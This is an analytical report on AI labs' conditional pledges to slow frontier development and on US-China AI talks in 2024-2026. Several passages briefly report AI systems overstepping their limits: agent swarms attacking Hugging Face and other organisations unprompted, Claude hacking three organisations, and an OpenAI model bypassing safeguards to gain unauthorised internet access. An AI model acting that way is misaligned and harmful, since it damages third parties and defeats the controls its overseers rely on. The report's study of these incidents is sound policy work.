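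## Offers to slow down if others do

Developers sometimes offer to slow down if their rivals do the same. Such an offer is better evidence of willingness to cooperate than a stated goal, because it names an agreement that the developer claims to accept. A rival can test an offer like "We will stop training for six months if you do" by stopping. If the developer then raises a new objection, that suggests it was less willing to cooperate than it claimed, which its stated goals may not have shown.

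The condition also protects a sincere company. Like Fearon's gunslingers, who may want peace but fear being the only one to disarm, a developer may want to slow down but fear doing so alone. It has less to fear if its promise takes effect only when others act, but the condition protects an insincere company just as well.

### When an offer costs nothing to make

Suppose a company that is unwilling to stop gains goodwill worth *b* by offering to stop if its rivals do. If the rivals accept, it loses *c*, either because it has to stop or because everyone sees it back out. If the chance of acceptance is *q*, the company expects to gain from the offer when *b* is greater than *qc*. For example, if *b* were $100 million and *c* were $5 billion, it would expect to gain as long as it put the chance of acceptance below 2 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected loss would be $500 million, and it would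 do better not to make the offer. A false offer to stop if every developer in the world stops therefore carries little risk, because they are unlikely to all accept, but it is riskier to make the same offer to one named competitor.

An offer can be empty in other ways too. The condition may be too vague for anyone to tell when it has been met, or whoever made the offer may have kept the right to decide that. If each of five companies promises to slow down once the other four have, all five can keep their promises without ever slowing down. To avoid this, one company has to slow down first, or all five have to agree on a date.

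Treaties that take effect only if others join can also fail to show which countries are willing to cooperate. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, which gives each of them a veto. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because several of the 44, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Yet from 1999 to 2025 only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon. The other nuclear powers were willing to stop testing even though the treaty's condition had not been met.

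### Conditions in the companies' own words

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for precautions. It promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

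The promise in OpenAI's charter is unusually generous, since the rival doesn't have to slow down or offer anything in return. It is also fairly precise, because it gives a probability and a time period. But the charter does not specify who estimates the probability, and OpenAI's leaders can decide which projects share their values. To invoke the clause, they would also have to announce that a competitor was winning, which would be awkward with investors.

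OpenAI has never announced that. One could argue that the condition was nearly met in 2026. Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, and Anthropic talks about safety at least as much as OpenAI does. But OpenAI could reply that it is not behind, or that AGI is more than two years away, and no outsider could overrule it.

It is unclear whether OpenAI still stands by the clause, which it has neither withdrawn nor repeated. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that gave the company good incentives. OpenAI has since removed the cap. It kept the charter when it restructured in 2025, and the charter was still on its website in June 2026. But its principles of April 2026 don't mention stepping aside for another project, as Euronews (2026) pointed out.

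Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to how dangerous they could be. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what their level required. With some exceptions, this promise did not depend on what rivals did. One exception, in the policy from October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

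Anthropic itself was the judge of all this, and it never announced that it had to pause. It could also avoid breaking a promise by changing it before it came due, and it did change a related one. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having fully done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy gave capability thresholds for ASL-4, though Obsolete noted that the policy lacked the warning-sign tests originally promised.

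Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The delay lasts until it can make that argument or loses its lead. Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. This argument is reasonable, and a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown could make it. But the new promise requires very little in a close race. It also gives rivals some control over Anthropic's safety decisions, because they can end a delay by catching up.

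OpenAI has a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs. In April 2025 it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective. OpenAI judges whether the condition holds and has apparently never announced that it does. If it keeps to these terms, outsiders will at least know when it uses the clause, an assurance they did not have with the condition in its charter.

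The offers with the broadest conditions come from interviews and essays. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." The criticism is fair, given the arithmetic above.

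| Commitment | Condition | Who judges it | Has it been met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018: stop competing and assist | A careful project that shares its values is close to AGI first | OpenAI | OpenAI has never said so |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026: pause training | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Anthropic | Anthropic never said so |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0: delay development | It has a significant lead and no strong argument that it has contained the risk | Anthropic | No declared case |
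| OpenAI's framework, 2025: possibly loosen safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | No announced case |
| Hassabis and Anthropic, 2026: pause or slow down | Everyone else does too | Nobody named | No |
| Amodei, November 2026: stop | Anthropic no longer believes it can build AI safely | Anthropic | No |

A developer's refusal to make an offer can be informative even if making it would require almost nothing. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties, and suspects that he thinks it would not. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Feasibility depends on other people, but if he thinks even a universal pause is undesirable, no offer from a rival could get him to accept one. He might still accept a slower pace. His position is not entirely clear, because in September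 he listed a full pause as the highest of four possible levels of agreement with China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

### How the offers became plans in 2026

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders mentioned a cap on the yearly growth of AI capability as one of several possibilities. By June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were calling for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. They also retreated from the company's goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028.

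In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals, takes "pacing" to mean controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. The employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Asking for tools was sensible, because nobody can rely on a promise to slow down if others do without a way to measure how fast the others are going.

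Amodei adopted the phrase for *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

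Amodei also explained why he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he thought delaying to study those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His goal of curing diseases with AI stayed the same, but his position on slowing down changed along with his view of what the extra time would achieve.

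Of his three steps, Anthropic committed to taking only the first, admitting embedded evaluators, on its own. The other two depended on rival companies and governments. Some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

The other companies' leaders answered within days. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Hassabis expressed support, Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its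 own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

Musk wrote, "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much smaller concession than Amodei proposed, because his main worry was that AI would speed up AI research inside the companies, and withholding finished models from customers would not prevent that.

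The only specific commitment in the four replies was Altman's promise to admit evaluators, which matched the one step Anthropic had taken without conditions. Osgood expected small conciliatory steps to work this way. How far either company has kept its promise is disputed. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, but thezvi argues that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

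Whether such exchanges can grow into a slowdown depends on what the companies actually prefer. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two players race. The model has four parameters: how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how bad it would be to lose control of the AI, and how uncertain the players are that the prize exists. Depending on these, one of four things happens:

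- Both players pause.
- Both race.
- Both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will exploit it.
- The leader pauses while the other sprints to catch up.

An offer to slow down if the other side does is most useful in the third case, because fear is then the only obstacle. If both sides prefer to race, the same offers have no effect. In the newspaper's view, Amodei wrote his essay for the fourth case, since he assumes that China would not stop and he wants export controls to hold it back. But the third case seems to describe the American companies better, at least if we believe them. OpenAI complains that it does not know what standards its rivals follow, as we would expect from a company in that position.

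The newspaper also doubts that anybody could verify a limit on self-improvement, because a data centre training a model's successor looks from outside like one answering users' questions. That is a good reason to put evaluators inside. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR has since used Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff to estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is a rough measure of speed from a single company that invited the researchers in, but it suggests that inspectors would have some chance of verifying a limit.

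### What they did alone

Anthropic and OpenAI had already held back somewhat without an agreement when they published their essays on 30 November. Anthropic delayed the *pretraining* of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then. It also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

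The company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were still moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for part of the delay.

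Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, although it may use it for safety and security work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which kind of research a project is. Even an honest developer may find this hard to decide, since a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful.

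OpenAI's main unilateral step was to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". It was also publishing its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI considers perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and hopes it can become part of a shared measure of progress. But according to UA.News, Pachocki has acknowledged that laboratories calculate it differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.

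The companies' larger proposals depend on action by others. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own. He also wants mandatory testing and a regulator that can block the training or release of models that pass capability thresholds without adequate safeguards. OpenAI proposed that developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold, beginning with whether people can monitor what the model is doing. It did not explain what role governments would play.

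Anthropic says everyone should wait 60 to 90 days together, but it will wait only 14 days alone, about a fifth as long. The difference is a rough measure of how much of its restraint depends on what others do. We would expect this gap from a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown and fears falling behind, but also from one that wants credit for a large proposal while committing to a small one.

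### Willingness or convenience

If these steps are costly signals, a company that did not mean them would have had to give up a lot to take them. Amodei says six weeks is substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's estimate partly supports him, since a company moving at twice the old pace gives up twice as much progress with each week of delay.

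Tech Trenches points out that no outsider saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic's products kept arriving on time. It also found that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale, which makes the delay look less like a gesture invented for the essay. Tech Trenches concedes that a company risks legal trouble if it makes a false statement in a prospectus, so something probably was delayed.

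Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, according to WSOC-TV. The rise is poor evidence of whether the delay cost the company anything. Investors could have read about the delay before the shares began trading, and an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy.

The clearest rival explanation is that recent incidents had frightened or embarrassed the companies. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Business Standard reported that OpenAI paused in September after an internal model bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Altman and Brockman did not mention this incident when they cited the pause as an example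 of consequential safety decisions. Almost any company would pause after losing control of a model, whether or not it would accept a joint limit, so the pause is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept one.

Anthropic's delay is somewhat better evidence, because Amodei says neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. Still, the delay came only four months after the company admitted that Claude had hacked three organisations.

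A developer that reacts to incidents may still be willing to cooperate, however. If it raises its estimate of the danger after an accident and slows down, it is doing what we would expect of an actor open to agreement, based on the worked illustration earlier in this report. We don't know whether its restraint will outlast the bad publicity.

The timing of Anthropic's share sale also invites suspicion. Amodei published his first essay while the company was preparing to go public and his second eleven days after its shares began trading. Karpf noted that the company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion around the same time. A reputation for caution may help to sell shares, and warning that a product might soon be dangerously powerful implies that it is powerful. But a wish to sell shares doesn't explain OpenAI's behavior well, since OpenAI put off its own listing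 for the year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic delayed training, since the company could have published the essay without a delay.

Karpf's main objection is that companies should not decide how fast the industry goes, and it would stand even if Amodei were entirely sincere. Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, though the two would probably disagree about how much influence Amodei's company should have over the rules.

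Critics suspect that developers make these offers to gain this influence. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, disagreed and judged that its leaders "aren't faking it". A company can be both sincere and self-interested. If it would slow down only if its rivals did, it must want something to bind them, so its wish for binding rules cannot show that it is insincere. A better test is whether the rules would bind the company as tightly as they bind everyone else.

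Amodei's proposals do fairly well on this test. A capability threshold restricts the leading developer first. He also says that federal law should let states set stricter rules and should not shield companies from lawsuits, which is the opposite of what a company seeking protection would normally want. However, the bill a company lobbies for is better evidence of what it wants than its chief executive's essay. A draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress leaked in October, and one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state ones, according to UA.News.

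Anthropic's earlier behaviour is harder to explain by incidents or a share sale. In the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees, Amodei held back the first version of Claude because he feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Amodei could not have known the loss would be so large, and the strength of the signal depends on the loss he expected at the time. Even so, he gave up a possible lead without asking rivals to do anything.

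In October 2026 he wrote that holding back a later model, Mythos, from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Tech Trenches quotes him. Withholding a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than not training one, because the company can still learn from it and use it internally. But these decisions are good evidence that Anthropic was cautious before it needed to sell shares. The evidence for OpenAI is weaker, because the pause that set it back most followed a failure of its own security.

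### How to find out

A rival could test Anthropic's offer by making a matching one. If OpenAI or Google publicly offered to wait 60 days before using each new frontier model to build the next, provided Anthropic did the same, Anthropic would have to agree or explain why not. A refusal would be strong evidence that Anthropic had wanted the law to slow its competitors more than itself. The rival would risk little, since its own wait would not begin until Anthropic agreed. If no rival makes such an offer, that is some evidence that they are unwilling to slow down even if Anthropic does.

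What happens in January will also be informative, but only if someone other than Anthropic reports on it. The embedded evaluators could publish the original schedule, the safety work Anthropic wanted to finish, and whether that work was done when training began. If Anthropic extended the delay after a competitor released a stronger model, that would be good evidence that it is willing to slow down. Starting on time would not be evidence of bad faith, because the safety work might be done. It would look worse if the evaluators reported that Anthropic had started with the work unfinished because it had lost its lead, though version 3.0 of its policy would allow this.

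The most useful evidence about OpenAI would be a pause that did not follow an accident. OpenAI could name a perplexity threshold in advance, let outsiders choose the text used to measure it, and promise to pause at that threshold until an evaluator confirmed that people could still monitor the model. A company unwilling to pause would avoid this promise, because anyone could tell from its own published figures when it had to do so.

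The companies' positions on legislation would also distinguish between the explanations, provided that the bill would burden the companies supporting it. Costly audits burden small developers most, so a large company gives up little by supporting an audit requirement. A threshold set just above the best existing model would restrict Anthropic and OpenAI long before it restricted their smaller competitors. If they supported such a bill when it was close to passing and one of their own models was about to cross the threshold, it would be hard to argue that they only wanted to restrict competitors.

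## The United States and China: declared supremacy and the agreements so far

When an American company offers to slow down if everyone else does, the offer depends on China. The American and Chinese governments have each declared that they want to lead the world in AI, and these aims sound incompatible. Yet they have reached several agreements on AI since 2024, including one a day after Trump said he wanted to leave AI exactly as it was.

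### What each government says it wants

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, notes that the plan put a stronger international position ahead of security and economic growth among AI's benefits. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership committee, that AI was a "strategic lever" in global technological competition. He also spoke of a "lead goose effect", in which the goose at the front of a V formation sets the course for the others.

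Later Chinese documents focus more on using AI than on leading in it. In 2025 the State Council set a target of 70 per cent AI penetration of China's society and economy within two years. In April of that year, Xi told the Politburo to emphasise practical applications.

The American documents are blunter. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an executive order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported that Trump used much the same language in November 2026, when he told reporters, "But whoever wins SI wins."

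The American aim is exclusive, since two countries can't both dominate. The Chinese aim is partly exclusive. Only one country can be the primary centre of innovation, but most of the benefits China hoped to gain from AI in its 2017 plan, such as growth and better public services, don't depend on the United States having less of them. Every country could also share in the global solidarity called for in China's 2025 plan.

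A country can pursue even an exclusive aim of this kind without going fast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "We must stay ahead" is compatible with a joint limit that slows both countries equally, because the United States could keep its lead. Trump's remark is harder to reconcile with a joint limit because it implies that the race has an end and that the winner takes everything. If he means that literally, a slowdown would only postpone the result. He did not say what winning would mean.

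### Whether either government wants superintelligence

Neither government has declared that it intends to build superintelligence as this report defines it. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke described the Trump administration as rather sceptical about AGI and more concerned with keeping American technology pre-eminent around the world. The Action Plan treated slow adoption by large organisations as a main obstacle to benefiting from AI. But several American companies say they want superintelligence, and government policy is to keep them ahead. The United States could therefore pursue superintelligence without its government ever adopting it as a goal.

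Experts disagree much more about China. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. Scott Kennedy, who studies the Chinese economy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that the Chinese see "multiple races" and are putting their own effort into manufacturing, robots and other applications. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, also thought that Beijing believed in AGI less than Washington did. Company valuations fit this view. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, compared OpenAI's valuation of nearly $800 billion with about $20 billion for leading listed Chinese AI companies.

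Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubts that China chose to be behind. He pointed out that the heads of top Chinese laboratories complain openly about their shortage of computing power, and that some have said they may never catch up. Such complaints suggest that the laboratories are trying to compete. In April 2023 the Politburo called on officials to take the development of "general artificial intelligence" seriously, although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. Several Chinese companies have also declared that they aim to build AGI, but this does not show that the state shares their aim.

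While China is short of advanced chips, we would expect much the same behaviour from it whether it is racing to AGI or mainly wants AI to be widely used. A government that wanted AGI but couldn't get the chips would also spread cheaper AI through its economy, and would probably present this as its chosen strategy. China's chip purchases might help to show which aim it has. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy with a licence, while China developed its own. A government that wanted to reach AGI quickly above all else would probably take every chip it could get. But a government that expected a long race might prefer not to depend on an American supplier, so the low orders only slightly favour the view that China mainly wants wide use.

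If China mainly wants AI in its factories, it would lose little from a cap on the most capable models, which should make it easier to bring to an agreement. But its negotiators could also ask why China should give anything up to prevent a danger that American companies are creating.

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed to begin official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva the following May. The Americans wanted to discuss AI that escapes human control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates dismissed this as an academic worry and soon turned the conversation to American export controls, the rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The meeting was an example of talking, the first rung on the ladder of cooperation set out near the start of this report.

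In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, although an observer might have concluded before then that Beijing had no interest in AI safety. This common rule, on the third rung, was narrow. The White House statement covered only that decision, although the Los Angeles Times describes the agreement as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Either country could still use AI to analyse radar data and warn a president of incoming missiles.

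The rule required little change from either side. The United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, and no government is known to want machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Neither side could check whether the other complied. Still, China had suspended separate talks on nuclear arms in July 2024 to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it agreed to this rule four months later, so its refusal on one nuclear subject did not predict a refusal on another.

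Sullivan called the Lima agreement "a breaking of the seal". He says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but it did not seem very interested. He is not a neutral judge of his successors, but his account is consistent with the absence of further official talks on AI for about two years after Geneva.

### What Mythos changed

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but held it back until June. The Los Angeles Times reported that the model alarmed American and Chinese officials, who quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump visited Beijing in May. That month Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre in Washington, still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China about governing AI. But Trump and Xi agreed during the visit to start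 an intergovernmental dialogue, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

Neither government changed its aims between 2024 and May 2026, but officials in both apparently came to think the danger was greater. In this report's earlier worked example, a higher estimate of the danger is one of the changes that can turn a refusal into an acceptance.

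Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who also lead the two countries' trade negotiations, took charge of the dialogue. China's Ministry of Commerce said they held its first session during trade talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. But Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reported that, by the American account, the first talks would be held in November.

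Because the AI dialogue runs alongside the trade talks, negotiators can exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs. Fearon thought this kind of compensation could make most disputes divisible. But a disagreement over tariffs could also interrupt the AI talks and stop the two countries from hearing about accidents, for reasons unrelated to safety.

On 24 September, the day he received Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said China held the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) relayed the remark from Bloomberg. Xi gave a different impression that day by urging the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). A day later the White House announced the dialogue and a channel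 for reporting incidents.

The channel belongs on the second rung, sharing information about dangers. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what one side would tell the other. VOA asked several specialists what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. Under Triolo's lower threshold, Washington would have had something to report if OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese server, whether or not they did any damage.

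Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report accidents. Without them, the US government might learn of an accident at an American laboratory from the news, at the same time as the Chinese government. Technical staff would have to run the channel, and both governments would have to trust each other with sensitive details. Xiao, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggests that the agencies concerned start by each naming an emergency contact. The two governments could build a formal system for crises later.

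In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries. The exchange would be another step on the second rung, and a useful one, because if American and Chinese laboratories tested for the same dangers in comparable ways, they would find it much easier to agree later on what a dangerous model is.

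### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the dangers of AI, according to a Xinhua account in Global Times (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The agreement on military decisions became public only the next day, when Bessent described it in a television interview. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that neither government included it in a written statement about the talks.

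This makes it hard to know what they agreed. In the same interview Bessent described the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should be involved in *any military decisions* that AI makes.
- AI should not be autonomous for *major military actions*.
- No *major military operation* should begin without a human being involved.

The first version would cover a drone that picks out and attacks a single truck. The other two probably would not, so they would allow a commander to approve an offensive and leave thousands of individual attacks to machines.

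The difference matters to both armed forces. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand American use of AI and drones, as Frudd reported. China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council. Liao also warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human would then be involved in every decision, as the agreement requires, but mainly to approve the machine's recommendation.

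At the White House on 20 November, Trump also announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Eight weeks earlier, he had expected no guardrails. He made the remark about whoever wins at the same press conference, so his aim had not changed. That aim fit his position on guardrails in September but would not have predicted the one he announced in November.

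The change may turn out to be only verbal. Trump also told Fox News that he wanted "reasonable" rules but would not accept any that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He had domestic reasons to sound more cautious, including midterm elections in which voters of both parties opposed unlimited data centre building, and a series of technology outages.

### What the agreements leave out

The table places the main steps on the ladder. The placing is the author's own judgement.

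| Date | What the governments agreed or announced | Rung | Published text | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | 1 | No joint text | None needed |
| November 2024 | People keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | 3 | White House statement | None |
| September 2026 | A regular dialogue on risks and benefits | 1 | Separate American and Chinese texts | None needed |
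| September 2026 | A channel for reporting incidents | 2 | Separate texts, without a definition of an incident | None |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | 3 | None | None |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Too vague to place | None | None |

None of the agreements between the two governments reaches the fourth rung, accepting outside checks, or the fifth, accepting limits on one's own development. The two rules on the third rung restrict how the armed forces may use AI, and neither would delay a training run. Even Xiao's proposals, which go well beyond what the governments have agreed, go no further than shared testing methods and lists of forbidden cyberattacks.

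The governments have not published a joint text of any of these agreements. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements from September, which are almost identical apart from the name of the dialogue. The next exchange was due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. This difference is trivial for a dialogue, but in a rule about weapons, one word could decide whether a government had broken it. There is no text to consult for the Shenzhen agreement.

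Even a written agreement would be difficult to verify. An inspector could not easily tell from a missile or drone whether a person would approve its next attack, because the same machine can run software that requires approval or software that doesn't. This is a smaller problem for nuclear weapons, since each government has its own reasons not to let a machine launch them. On a battlefield, the side that takes people out of the decision may react faster. Each army has reason to fear that the other will do so first, so both governments could end up removing people even if they sincerely wanted to keep them in charge.

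China and the United States also disagree about who should write the rules. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role, while Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A treaty between the two countries alone would avoid this disagreement, but neither has proposed one that limits how capable AI may become.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree to. He reasons that the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to think it can catch up. That would explain why both sides avoid the most demanding agreements, even if neither opposes agreements in general.

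### The chip rule

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released new restrictions on China's access to computing power. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company headquartered in China, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure used in American export law, or about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips by the author's arithmetic. Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the rule would stop a Chinese company from renting enough to train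 one, though a hospital chain could still rent what it needs.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) noted that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), Commerce said the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Bessent heads the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so he was also responsible for a rule that cuts off much of China's access to frontier computing.

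Bessent argued that these positions are consistent, despite appearances. He treated the race and the rule on military decisions as separate matters, and said that American laboratories need their lead to defend the country against cyberattacks by "dangerous" Chinese models. A government can reasonably want both to stay ahead of a rival and to avoid starting a war with it by accident.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But Xi did not cancel the meeting. He greeted Trump at the airport, and the Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In Geneva two years earlier, Chinese delegates had let export controls dominate the talks. This time, if Bessent's account is accurate, China agreed to a rule even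 though the new controls were tighter. Xi had other reasons to be friendly, since he needed Trump's help to stop further controls and extend a trade truce that runs out on 10 January.

Xiao argued in September that Washington says it wants to discuss shared dangers while treating China's frontier AI as a threat to be met with sanctions and export controls. Xiao recommended that governments avoid new technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but Washington did not follow this advice in November. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke listed earlier examples. The international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research laboratory, on an export restriction list.

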